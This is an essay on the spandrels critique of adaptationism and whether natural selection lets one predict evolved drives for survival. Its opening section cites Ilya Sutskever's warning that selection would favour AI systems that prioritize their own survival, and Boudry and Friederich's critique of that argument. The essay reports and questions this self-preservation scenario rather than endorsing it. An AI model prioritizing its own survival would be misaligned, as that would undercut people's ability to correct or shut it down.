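# The spandrels critique of adaptationism and what it implies for predicting evolved drives

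## The inference from natural selection to a drive for survival

Natural selection is the process by which some inherited characteristics become more common in a population because the individuals that carry them leave more descendants. It explains why animals have eyes and wings, and it explains much of their behaviour, such as fleeing predators, defending feeding grounds and storing food for the winter. These examples may seem to suggest a general rule that anything that evolved will try to survive and gather resources. The question is whether knowing that selection produced something is enough to predict that it has a drive, meaning a standing disposition to seek something across many situations.

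The rule matters most for things that nobody has yet observed. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich describe how it applies to imagined aliens. An alien intelligence would almost certainly trace back to natural selection, so it might well share the human appetite for dominance and power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to do any job a human can. In interviews dating from 2016 to 2019, he warned that unless people program such systems correctly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". He inferred a motive to survive directly from the process of selection.

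Biologists were arguing over a related inference long before. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked their colleagues' habit of explaining each trait of an organism with an adaptive story. Nine years earlier, Lewontin had written what became the standard short statement of how selection works.

### What natural selection requires

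A trait is a characteristic of an organism, such as the length of its legs or a tendency to freeze at a loud noise. Genes influence traits, and the different versions of a gene are called alleles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with especially long legs run faster, catch more prey and so avoid starvation. Their offspring inherit the long legs and breed in turn, and over many generations long legs spread through the population.

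Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: the contribution that parents make to future generations correlates with the contribution that their offspring make.

The population will evolve while all three conditions hold. Because Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, he concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, whether they are molecules, organisms or whole species. Later versions of the list, including his own, usually relax the condition on heredity so that only the trait has to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall individuals have more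 offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on.

A drought on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, shows the conditions at work. In 2004 and 2005 food ran short, and the medium ground finch had to compete for it with the large ground finch. In a paper annotated by Science in the Classroom as *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches*, Lamichhaney and colleagues studied a stretch of DNA that affects beak size. It comes in two versions, S for small beaks and L for large, and each bird carries two copies. The researchers tested 71 medium ground finches that went through the drought, of which 37 survived and 34 died. S made up 61% of the copies among the survivors and 37% among the dead. Pooling the two groups gives S a share of about 50% before the drought,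 so its share rose by about 11 percentage points in a single episode.

Those figures cover variation and differential fitness, but not heredity, the remaining condition. Deaths alone do not satisfy it. Godfrey-Smith treats culling as one part of the process, because the change has to reach the next generation. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, Grant and Grant put it between 0.5 and 0.9 for these birds' body and beak measurements, so the change does reach the next generation.

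Population geneticists express the change as an equation. Let p be the frequency of S and q the frequency of L, and let a, b and c be the fitness of birds with two copies of S, one copy of each, and two copies of L. The frequency of S after selection is then

p′ = (ap² + bpq) / (ap² + 2bpq + cq²)

The denominator is the average fitness of the population, so an allele spreads when its carriers do better than average, whatever that average is. Lamichhaney and colleagues estimated a selection coefficient of 0.59 against birds with two copies of L, which means that c is 0.41 when a is 1. Birds with one copy of each allele had intermediate survival, so b is about 0.7. Starting from p = 0.5, the equation gives 0.60. That is close to the observed 61%, as expected, since the coefficient comes from the same birds.

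### Fitness and adaptation

Fitness in this technical sense is an individual's expected contribution to the next generation, which has little to do with health or strength. Mark Ridley's textbook, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, defines it as the average number of offspring an individual leaves, relative to the average member of the population. The popular phrase "survival of the fittest", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness traces to Herbert Spencer in 1864, encourages people to take "fitness" to mean the ability to stay alive, but survival contributes to fitness only insofar as it leads to descendants.

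Nor does selection require a fight over resources. Lewontin's example is a pair of bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, selection takes place although nothing is scarce. Godfrey-Smith works through a case of this kind. Type A splits in two every day and type B every two days, and no individual dies before it splits. The daily growth factor λ of each type solves the equation

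1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring produced at that age. For A this reduces to 1 = 2/λ, so λ is 2. For B it is 1 = 2/λ², so λ is the square root of 2, about 1.41. If the two types start in equal numbers, after ten days there are 32 of type A for every one of type B. Every individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, so a simple count of offspring misses the difference; what matters here is speed. Type B, whose members last twice as long before they split, is the one that dwindles.

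An adaptation is a trait that exists because selection favoured it for what it does. This definition is partly historical, which makes it hard to show that a trait meets it. The finches that survived the drought had smaller beaks than those that died, but they also had smaller bodies, and the two measurements are strongly correlated (0.7 to 0.8). The drought could have selected for small beaks, with small bodies as a by-product, or the reverse. Lamichhaney and colleagues needed a regression analysis to separate the two. They concluded that beak size was more important, though selection may also have acted on body size. Someone who had weighed the birds but never measured their beaks could easily have concluded that body size was the main target of selection.

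### How far prediction reaches

Evolutionary biologists can make successful predictions, and some of the best evidence comes from two species of finch that Grant and Grant followed on Daphne Major from 1972 to 2001. To predict short-term change in a trait, they multiplied the strength of selection on it by its heritability. If the birds that survive to breed exceed the earlier average by one unit, and heritability is 0.7, the next generation should shift by 0.7 units. Across ten cases, predicted and observed changes correlated at 0.83.

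The method was no help over the full thirty years. Grant and Grant concluded that nobody could have predicted at the start what body size and beak shape the two species would have at the end, because the direction of selection depended on a fluctuating environment. A drought in 1976 and 1977 left mostly large, tough seeds and favoured large beaks. *Fluctuating selection* recounts that heavy rain in 1983 brought back plants with small, soft seeds and reversed the trend within a few years. The drought of 2004 and 2005 favoured small beaks in the same species on the same island, because by then the large ground finch was competing for the food.

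Lewontin's conditions can be used to predict particular traits only when combined with facts about the environment and about what varies. A prediction of survival drives is bolder than anything the Grants attempted, since it is supposed to hold without those facts. It requires some traits to be advantageous nearly everywhere, and for wild organisms that claim has real support. Boudry and Friederich, who criticize the argument as applied to AI, accept that an instinct for self-preservation and for obtaining resources raises inclusive fitness in virtually all circumstances. (Inclusive fitness also counts the offspring of others whom an individual helps to rear, suitably weighted.) The exceptions they list are social insects that die defending the hive and parents that risk their lives for their young.

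### The gene's-eye view

A more general argument for the same conclusion starts from the gene. George C. Williams argued in the 1960s that selection sorts alleles by whether they do better or worse than the alternatives in the population. Richard Dawkins made the idea famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). In *A Survival Machine* (1996), he credits the substance to Williams, W. D. Hamilton and earlier biologists, and claims the rhetoric and the working out of its implications as his own. On this view, an animal is a machine that carries its own building instructions. If a predator eats the machine, the instructions are destroyed too. Genes pass through the generations only if the bodies carrying them live long enough to reproduce, so every gene in a living animal, new mutations aside, has come down through an unbroken line of ancestors that did so.

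That argument doesn't depend on the animal being a wolf or a finch, or even on its having DNA. Dawkins generalises from genes to replicators. A replicator is anything that copies itself, or that something else copies, and whose nature affects how often it is copied. He expects life on other planets to lack DNA but to have some kind of replicator, and he holds that selection will occur wherever replicators can have indefinitely many descendants. After enough copying, the replicators that remain are those that were good at getting copied, and this seems to require a body that looks after itself. The gene's-eye view therefore seems to imply that any organism will have survival drives.

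Godfrey-Smith doubts that replicators are this fundamental. Selection needs only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and sexual organisms meet that standard without copying themselves. His objection does little to weaken the prediction of survival drives, which could be restated in terms of heredity. A more serious problem for the prediction is that the "selfishness" in Dawkins's title is a metaphor about genes, and what helps a gene spread can harm the animal that carries it.

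### Four steps

Written out in full, the inference from "it evolved" to "it will seek survival and resources" has four steps:

1. The trait exists because selection favoured it.
2. What selection favours serves the survival of its bearer.
3. Development can supply the variation that selection needs.
4. The system whose behaviour we want to predict undergoes selection of the same kind.

The inference depends on all of these claims, though people who make it rarely state them all. A trait's present usefulness does not settle whether selection favoured it in the past. A disposition may have arisen as a side effect of something else, as small bodies might have among the finches, or it may have spread by chance.

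The link between selection and survival is easy to overstate. In Dawkins's own account, the body must both avoid being eaten and reproduce, and survival is a means to reproduction. The two coincide in most animals most of the time, so the generalisation that selection produces a drive to survive looks secure. But the prediction must also cover cases where survival does not serve reproduction.

Dawkins thinks that if selection favoured a rhinoceros with a shorter, blunter or thinner horn, development could easily produce one, since genes can achieve almost anything by small steps from what already exists. He contrasts his view with that of the biologist Brian Goodwin, who might hold that only certain shapes of horn are possible, but he concedes that the question is open and that embryology could impose serious limits. The same question applies to drives, because selection can strengthen a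 disposition to hoard or to flee only if development produces some individuals with more of it.

Lewontin's conditions do least to secure the requirement that selection be of the same kind, because they leave open who or what does the selecting. Godfrey-Smith holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and he seems right for the purpose of defining selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction is crucial for predicting traits. Their example is the dog. Dogs vary in temperament and pass it on, and people have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. All three conditions hold, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, nearly the opposite of what the rule about evolved things predicts. Breeders have also successfully selected other dogs, such as pit bull terriers, for aggression towards other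 animals or strangers.

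## What Gould and Lewontin argued in 1979

Anyone who infers a survival drive from natural selection has to assume that the drive exists because selection favoured it. Gould, a palaeontologist, and Lewontin, a geneticist, thought their colleagues made such assumptions far too easily. They made their case in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, which the Royal Society of London published in September 1979. They criticised adaptationism, the view that most traits of organisms are adaptations, or that biologists should study them as if they were. They accepted that adaptations exist but objected to how biologists decided which traits were adaptations.

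### San Marco and Dr Pangloss

The paper opens in St Mark's Basilica (San Marco) in Venice, where the central dome rests on four rounded arches. Wherever two neighbouring arches meet at a right angle, a tapering triangular surface fills the gap between them and the dome. Gould and Lewontin call these surfaces spandrels. A mosaic covers each one, with an evangelist in the wide upper part and, below him, a man representing one of four biblical rivers, who pours water from a pitcher into the narrow space at the bottom. Gould and Lewontin argue that the spandrels came before the pictures, because a dome on four arches always leaves four triangles, and the mosaicists made good use of them. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had planned the building around them.

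Their next example is human sacrifice among the Aztecs. The anthropologist Michael Harner had proposed that the practice arose because the Aztecs were chronically short of meat, and the biologist E. O. Wilson used his proposal to illustrate an inherited human disposition to eat meat. But only people of high rank ate the victims, and they usually ate only the limbs. Gould and Lewontin, drawing on the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, suspected that the Aztecs killed for religious and political reasons and that some of them then made use of the bodies. In both examples, the current use of a thing is a poor guide to why it exists. Biologists have since adopted "spandrel" for a byproduct, meaning a trait that arose as a side effect of other traits, whether or not it later acquired a use.

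Dr Pangloss, a character in Voltaire's *Candide*, believes that he lives in the best of all possible worlds. He holds that noses exist to carry spectacles, mistaking a use of noses for the reason they exist. When he catches a venereal disease, he says that the world could not do without it, because Europeans would have no chocolate if Columbus had not caught it in the West Indies. Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists reasoned about the flaws of organisms in much the same way.

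### Traits and trade-offs

Gould and Lewontin attacked a method in which biologists split an organism into traits and explain each as the best possible design for some function. They argued that organisms are not naturally divided into separate traits. The human chin, for example, may be only a product of how two growing regions of the jaw interact.

Many traits are worse than they could be, and biologists explain them as compromises. A shell thick enough to stop a predator, for example, may be too heavy to carry quickly. Such trade-offs exist, but Gould and Lewontin objected that biologists assumed them by default. Biologists treated a defect in one part as a contribution to the best design for the whole, so selection remained the explanation whether the part was good or bad.

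Gould and Lewontin expected colleagues to protest that their account of adaptationism was a caricature, since every biologist admits that some evolution is not adaptive. They replied that biologists admitted the alternatives in principle but ignored them in daily work. For example, many would grant that gene frequencies can change by chance, but add that this matters only in populations so small that they will soon die out. George Romanes had similarly complained in 1900 that Alfred Russel Wallace never ruled out causes other than selection but never recognized any either.

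Gould and Lewontin describe four styles of argument that sustain the habit. One is to replace each failed adaptive explanation with another. Biologists once thought the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they kept out large particles like a sieve. Anthropologists first explained the shape of Inuit faces as protection against cold, and then as a way to produce and withstand strong chewing forces. Gould and Lewontin accept that the newer explanations may be right. But they question whether the failure of one adaptive explanation should always lead to a search for another, rather than to doubt about whether the feature is "for" anything.

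A weaker version of the argument is to assume that an adaptive explanation must exist even though nobody has found it. Costa and Bisol (1978) expected genetic variation in deep-sea animals to correlate with environmental stability. When they found no correlation, they concluded that different groups must have different adaptive strategies. Adaptationists can also blame the lack of an explanation on ignorance of how the organism lives. Wallace argued in 1899 that every detail of colour and form in land snails could be adaptive, because differences in sunshine, wind or vegetation too slight for people to notice might matter greatly to a snail.

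The remaining style is to look only at a trait's present usefulness. A label beside a model of *Tyrannosaurus* in Boston's Museum of Science said that its tiny front legs were a puzzle but might have helped it get up from lying down. Gould and Lewontin don't doubt that it used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, and helping the animal stand would not explain why the legs shrank. Gould and Lewontin suggest that as selection enlarged the head and hind legs, developmental links between body parts may have made the front legs smaller as a side effect. Biologists can test this by measuring how the sizes of parts vary together across related animals.

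In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett replies that a succession of adaptive explanations may simply show scientists correcting their mistakes, as they should, and that the complaint would be stronger if Gould and Lewontin had a serious alternative to offer. This reasonably defends the work on clam shells, since a biologist can check whether the zigzags keep out large particles, but it does little to defend Costa and Bisol, who had no new explanation to check.

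### The bluebirds

The most detailed case in the paper is a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash (1976). He put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away foraging. When the resident returned, Barash counted the bird's aggressive approaches to the model and to his mate. He ran this test three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. In the first test, both males were highly aggressive towards the model and less so, though still substantially, towards their mates. Aggression towards the model then declined steadily, and aggression towards the females fell almost to zero.

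Barash interpreted this as an adaptation against adultery. A strange male near the nest before the eggs are laid suggests that the female may have mated with him. If other females are available, a male who drives off his mate and finds another may avoid raising a rival's young. Once the eggs are laid, the intruder can no longer father them, so the male gains nothing by attacking his mate.

Gould and Lewontin point out a simpler possibility, habituation, which Barash did not test. Both males saw the same stuffed bird three times, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. By the second time, a male may have recognized it as harmless and left his mate alone for that reason. Barash's design cannot separate this explanation from his own. To do so, Gould and Lewontin propose showing the stuffed bird to a male for the first time after his mate has laid, which would require only more nests.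 He should be fairly calm if Barash is right, but as aggressive as Barash's males were at first if habituation explains the decline.

Morton, Geitgey and McGrath (1978) repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and added a stuffed female. They hoped to confirm Barash's result but could not. The males never approached their mates aggressively after inspecting the model, at any stage of nesting. One female flew off with the stuffed female's head, and females attacked the stuffed female more than males attacked the stuffed male.

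Instead of concluding that Barash might have been wrong, Morton and colleagues suggested that unmated females might be scarce in their species and common in his. If so, a male mountain bluebird could risk driving away a mate he suspected, while a male eastern bluebird would do better to keep his. Morton's group wrote that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory, "as we presume any careful study would." Gould and Lewontin asked, "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study". By "theory" they meant the use of selection to explain particular cases, not evolution itself, which they did not doubt.

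Researchers had explained aggression towards females as adaptive in one species and its absence as adaptive in the other. If aggression had risen after the eggs were laid, someone could have argued that the male had more to lose by then. If an explanation fits all of these results, none of them is evidence for it. Some adaptive stories can be tested, and Gould and Lewontin retell one that failed at once. Herbert Spencer reasoned that the ridges on fingertips must protect sweat glands that opened between them, but Francis Galton told him that the glands open along the tops of the ridges. Morton's suggestion could also be tested, by counting the unmated females in both species. But the bluebird studies never tested the assumption that the behaviour was an adaptation of some kind.

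A later genetic study found that 19% of eastern bluebird chicks were not the offspring of the male at their nest, according to UGA Research Magazine. Males of this species therefore run a real risk of raising another male's young, yet in their experiments Morton and colleagues saw none of the aggression towards mates that Barash's reasoning would lead one to expect. The males may guard against the risk in some other way, but a biologist who predicted aggression towards mates from the risk alone would have been wrong.

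### Five alternatives

Gould and Lewontin list five possible explanations for traits that are not direct adaptations to present conditions, and they call the list incomplete. They use "adaptation" here for any good fit between an organism and its environment, whatever produced it.

1. Neither selection nor adaptation. Gene frequencies change by chance in any finite population (genetic drift), and chance can even establish an allele that selection weakly opposes.
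2. Selection on something else. In some mites, flies and beetles, females reproduce while still larvae and their young eat them from the inside; selection favoured rapid breeding on short-lived supplies of fungus, and the larval form of the mothers is mainly a byproduct.
3. Selection without adaptation, or adaptation without selection. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs can spread without making its carriers any better suited to their surroundings, while genetically identical corals can grow into different shapes that suit different currents.
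4. Several equally good adaptations. Land snails of the genus *Cerion* on windy coasts in the Bahamas have white, thick, squat shells, but reach them by 12 different combinations of growth patterns, and there may be no selective reason why one island has one combination and another island a different one.
5. A later use for something already present. If blushing turns out to help people attract mates, that will not explain why blood is red.

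These alternatives differ in how much they leave selection to explain. The snails' shells are adaptations, and history explains only which of the equivalent versions evolved. Selection also produced the larval mothers, but it acted on how quickly they breed. Drift doesn't involve selection, and the corals' shapes may not require it either, since the current can mould them as they grow.

Gould and Lewontin do not say how often each alternative on their list is the right one. *Splendor and misery of adaptation*, a later paper that shares their worry about adaptive stories, describes their argument as purely qualitative. That is slightly unfair, since they give a formula for the fate of new mutations under drift. But they do not estimate what share of traits are byproducts, and they chose their examples of bad reasoning themselves. The examples show that biologists made these mistakes in print,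 but they cannot show how common the mistakes were, or that most of the traits in question were not adaptations.

### Body plans

Gould and Lewontin also wanted to revive an approach from continental Europe that starts from the whole organism. Its central concept is the *Bauplan* (German for "ground plan"), the basic body plan shared by a large group of animals. The approach comes in two forms, and they accepted only the weaker one.

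Under the strong form, selection explains only superficial changes, such as the blindness of moles and the webbed feet of ducks, while body plans and the transitions between them require some other mechanism, unknown and perhaps internal to the organism. Gould and Lewontin reject this as "close to an appeal to mysticism". Under the weak form, which needs no unknown mechanism, selection may change body plans too, but an organism's parts are so closely integrated that only a few paths of change are open. A biologist would then learn more about why evolution took one of those paths by studying the constraints than by studying selection.

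Their main example, from the German palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, is a pattern of branching, V-shaped lines that recurs in molluscs and in the superficially similar brachiopods, as ridges, grooves, colouring or mineral structure. Seilacher thought that some regular process in the shell-building tissue must generate it. In most species it seems to do nothing. Some clams with the coloured pattern live buried in sediment, and others have an outer layer so thick that it hides the colours. But in one flattened clam, *Corculum cardissa*, triangles of the pattern form translucent windows in an otherwise opaque shell, and algae that live inside the clam grow beneath them. Someone who studied only that clam would probably conclude that the pattern evolved to let in light.

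Seilacher's case is stronger than the tyrannosaur's because he had independent signs of where the pattern was useful. The pattern varies a lot between individuals in species where it appears to do nothing, and much less in species where engineering considerations suggest it has a function, as expected if selection maintained it only in the species that use it.

Gould and Lewontin state that they, like Darwin, regard natural selection as the most important mechanism of evolution. They quote his protest, in the last edition of the *Origin of Species* (1872), that he had always called selection "the main, but not the exclusive means of modification". In *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (1995), the biologist David Queller objects that they rely on the older Darwin, who had turned to other mechanisms under pressure from mistaken arguments about heredity and the age of the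 earth. The objection has some merit, but the sentence Darwin was defending in 1872 was already in the first edition. In any case, Darwin's opinion cannot settle how common byproducts are.

### Spandrels or pendentives

Critics attacked the example that gave the paper its title. Strictly speaking, a spandrel is the roughly triangular area between an arch and the rectangular frame around it, whereas the curved triangles beneath the dome of San Marco are pendentives. The biologist Alasdair Houston pointed out the difference in 1990, as Dennett acknowledges, and returned to it in *Are the spandrels of San Marco really panglossian pendentives?* (1997).

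Dennett argues that the mistake goes beyond vocabulary. A builder who puts a dome on four arches must put something in the corners, but it need not be a pendentive. Byzantine builders had long known another solution, the squinch, a small arch built across the corner. Pendentives provide a smooth surface ideal for mosaics, and Dennett says the Venetians built San Marco largely to display mosaics. He concludes that the pendentives are adaptations, since the builders chose them from several options for what they could do. If "spandrel" means only that something has to fill the corner, it refers to a design problem, and the existence of design problems is not evidence against adaptationism.

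Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, disagreed with both sides in 1996. According to *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)*, he explained that pendentives carry the weight of the dome down to its supports, and that heavy masonry behind them stops the dome from pushing those supports outwards, so they are not leftover space. He also argued that Dennett had overstated the range of alternatives, because squinches would have worked only for much smaller domes.

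Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, answered that the argument concerned only the number and general shape of the pendentives. There are four, and they are roughly triangular, whatever load they bear. He proposed using "spandrel" for any space left over by another design decision. This keeps the example's logic intact but makes it somewhat less persuasive. The builders did not choose to have four corners, but they needed something strong in each from the start, so it is hard to describe the pendentives themselves as a side effect that somebody later found useful.

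Dennett's question about alternatives matters more to the biology. The structure's name is irrelevant, and so is its load, because a byproduct can do important work, as *Why did the human brain size evolve?* points out using San Marco as its example. Claiming that one trait had to accompany another means claiming that development could not readily have produced one without the other, and that requires evidence just as an adaptive explanation does. Gould and Lewontin assumed the pendentives were necessary because it looked obvious, which is how they accused their colleagues of treating function. Seilacher's clams would have made a better central example for the paper because they offered something to measure.

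### The charge of caricature

Queller wrote his critique as a parody, to show how persuasive colourful writing can make a weak argument. He calls the original paper a rhetorical masterpiece and accuses Gould and Lewontin of describing, or inventing, a class of biologists who always mistake byproducts for adaptations. He also notes that sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour, had made claims about human nature that many people on the left disliked, and that Gould and Lewontin were known for their interest in Marxism. Queller admits that his rhetoric could mislead readers into thinking their motives were entirely political. Their motives are irrelevant to whether Barash should have tested for habituation.

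Dennett makes the charge of caricature more precise. He argues that nobody has ever believed that every feature of every organism is an adaptation. Even a perfectly designed factory produces waste paper, which has no purpose. This refutes the extreme doctrine, but Gould and Lewontin had said in 1979 that their colleagues did not hold it. They objected to how biologists studied particular organisms, and answering that objection requires examining the biologists' work.

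Queller jokes that Pangloss belongs on Gould and Lewontin's side, since Pangloss does not say that venereal disease is good for anything but treats it as a consequence of something else. Gould and Lewontin's own list explains the larval mothers in the same way, but they had classed Pangloss's speech as a trade-off. Both kinds of explanation account for a useless or harmful feature by its connection with a useful one, but adaptationists who appeal to a trade-off also claim that the whole arrangement is the best available, which calling the feature a byproduct does not imply. Pangloss insists that his disease is indispensable in the best of worlds, so Gould and Lewontin seem to have read him correctly. In a living animal, trade-offs and byproducts can be very hard to tell apart, because judging whether an arrangement is the best available requires knowing the possible alternatives.

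Queller concedes that the critique had some truth in it, because sociobiologists in the 1970s rushed to publish adaptive hypotheses, sometimes with little evidence. He regards this as a normal stage in the use of a new tool, and insists that the hypotheses are testable, though testing takes time. He also cites Dorothy Winsor's finding that a large fraction of the papers that refer to Gould and Lewontin mention the nonadaptive alternatives, explain why these do not work in the case at hand, and settle on an adaptive explanation. Queller takes this as a sign that the alternatives have not led to much. But those papers at least address a rival explanation before accepting the adaptive one, which Barash had not done.

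## Traits that exist without having been selected for

Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists for assuming adaptation without testing the alternatives. Their criticism matters for predicting drives to the extent that those alternatives actually occur. A trait can become common without being useful to the animals that carry it, either because it is tied to another trait that selection favours or because it spreads by chance.

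### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), uses a toy he first described in 1984 to distinguish a trait that causes success from traits that accompany it. A closed container holds large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. Disks divide it into levels, and the holes in them get smaller towards the bottom. After a good shake, the green balls lie at the bottom and the red ones are still at the top. If reaching the bottom counts as success, the toy has selected green balls, but they got there because of their size, and painting a large ball green would not have helped it get there.

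There is selection for a trait in a population if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, whether or not the trait causes the difference (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*). Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. If animals with hearts leave more offspring than animals without them, there is selection of both traits, but presumably selection for pumping alone. On Sober's account, only the pumping would then be an adaptation.

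Genes commonly tie traits together in two ways. One gene may affect several traits (pleiotropy), so selection for a helpful effect also spreads a useless or harmful one. Two genes may also lie close together on a chromosome, so they are usually inherited together and selection for one also spreads the other ("hitchhiking").

Gould and Lewontin had included later uses of existing features in their list of alternatives. In 1982 Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word exaptation for a feature that helps an organism now, although selection did not build it for its present role. Darwin had described an example. Soft seams between the bones of a young mammal's skull let the head squeeze through the birth canal, and people had admired them as an adaptation for birth. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have the seams too. Other exaptations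 began as byproducts. A snail that grows by coiling a tube around an axis leaves a space down the middle, and a few species keep their eggs there.

Selection may later improve an exaptation for its new role, so Gould argued that biologists cannot infer how a feature began even from good design. They need historical evidence or comparisons with related species.

### Can selection tell linked traits apart?

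In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini went much further than Gould and Lewontin. If two traits always occur together in a population, as a heart's pumping and thumping do, then the claim that selection was for pumping is a claim about what would have happened if the two had occurred separately. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that selection could respond to such a possibility only if it had a mind, or if there were general laws about which traits selection favors. Selection has no mind, and they denied that there are such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances. Some creatures benefit from being small and others from being big. They concluded that no theory of natural selection can explain why organisms have the traits they do.

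Sober replies that selection for a trait is simply a matter of cause and effect. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that someone who gets drunk on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient was responsible by trying each without the other. Biologists can likewise knock out one of two linked genes, then the other, then both, and compare how well the animals reproduce. The causal fact they discover does not depend on their minds.

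Fodor asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. Vignieri, Larson and Hoekstra (2010), in *The selective advantage of crypsis in mice*, answered a similar question about the pale mice of Florida's sand dunes. They set out light and dark plasticine mice on different backgrounds. Models that matched the ground had a strong advantage over both lighter and darker ones, so matching the ground protected the mice, rather than paleness itself.

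Model lizards, which vary in colour but cannot run, can also separate the effects of colour from those of behaviour. *Camouflage versus running performance as strategies against predation in a lizard* describes a species in which dark lizards ran more slowly than light ones on dark ground, so either trait might have caused differences in survival there. Predators attacked 7 dark models and 16 light ones on dark ground, and 16 dark models and 5 light ones on light ground. Colour alone therefore affects the risk of attack, though speed may also matter.

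As for laws, Sober points out that biologists have plenty of general models that specify when a trait will be selected for. One is R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio (1930). In any species, if a randomly mating population contains more males than females, and sons take as many resources to rear as daughters, there will be selection for producing daughters.

In a reply to critics written for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini said they had never denied that some traits cause fitness and others merely accompany it, or that scientists can find out which is which. They claimed that the theory of natural selection cannot itself make the distinction. Yet they also wrote, in the same reply, that nobody can make it without a breeder whose intentions settle the matter. That is hard to reconcile with their other statements, and the plasticine mice count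 against it. Intentions don't settle the matter even where people are involved, since farmers who give antibiotics to livestock select for resistant bacteria without wanting to.

A modest part of their argument survives and is relevant to drives. The theory of natural selection alone isn't enough to determine which of several linked traits was selected for, so researchers have to investigate each case.

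### How selection on one trait moves another

Quantitative geneticists have an equation for what happens when linked traits evolve together:

change = Gβ

Here β is a list of selection gradients, one for each trait. A gradient measures how much relative fitness rises with a trait while the other measured traits stay the same, so it is an estimate of selection for that trait. G is a table of the genetic variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the genes that raise one also raise the other. For two traits, A and B, the equation becomes

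change in A = (variance of A × β for A) + (covariance × β for B)

change in B = (covariance × β for A) + (variance of B × β for B)

Suppose traits A and B each have a genetic variance of 1, and their genetic covariance is 0.6. If selection favours higher values of A with a gradient of 0.5 and does not act on B, then A rises by 0.5 in a generation and B rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. B evolves quickly even though it does not affect fitness.

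Now suppose B is harmful, with a gradient of −0.2. B still rises, by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, while A rises by 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38. A biologist who measured only B might well conclude that selection favoured it, even though selection opposed it. B falls only if its gradient is below −0.3. How strongly traits covary depends on how development links them, and those links can evolve, so the equation is most reliable over short periods.

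### The human chin

The chin is a good test of these ideas because no other living primate has one. Biologists have proposed that it helps the jaw withstand chewing, that it resists stresses from the tongue during speech, or that it attracts mates. Gould and Lewontin suspected it was a byproduct.

In *Selection played a role in the evolution of the human chin*, Pampush (2015) measured chin development in 123 kinds of primate and reconstructed how fast it had changed. On the branch leading to humans, it changed about 77 times faster than the background rate for primates. He concluded that selection was involved, which is probably right, but the high rate isn't enough to tell us what the selection was for. In the worked example above, trait B has no effect on fitness, yet it rises at more than half the speed of trait A.

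In *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026) took 46 measurements on each of 532 skulls and their lower jaws, from 15 species and subspecies of ape, including humans. They estimated the same measurements for the common ancestors and tested whether drift could explain the change along each branch of the family tree. Their statistic should average 46 under drift alone, one for each measurement. On the human branch since the split from chimpanzees, it was about 120, far too high for drift alone to explain, and it remained too high across the plausible range of population sizes. For bonobos it was about 41, which drift could easily produce. On most other branches, skulls had changed less than expected under drift, a sign that selection was holding them steady.

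The researchers then worked backwards through the equation for correlated response. They used the change in each measurement, and how the measurements varied together, to calculate the selection gradients that would have produced those changes. Nine of the jaw measurements describe the chin region. If selection had favored a chin, all nine should have changed in the predicted direction, with selection gradients in that same direction.

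Only three of the nine chin traits changed in the direction selection favoured, among them the height of the front of the jaw. Three more showed no significant selection, and the other three changed in the opposite direction to the one selection favoured. For example, the distance from a shelf of bone inside the jaw to the base of the chin shrank by about 10%, although selection was estimated to favour an increase. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues conclude that the chin is largely a byproduct of selection for smaller front teeth and of changes to the skull that came with upright walking.

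"Largely" is accurate because a third of the measurements did show direct selection. The calculation also has weaknesses. It can attribute selection only to the traits the researchers measured, so if selection acted on something else, such as the tongue, the gradients will be misleading. It uses correlations between visible traits instead of genetic correlations, and assumes they stayed much the same for millions of years. The nine measurements cover the front of the jaw in all apes, because other apes have no projecting chin to compare with ours.

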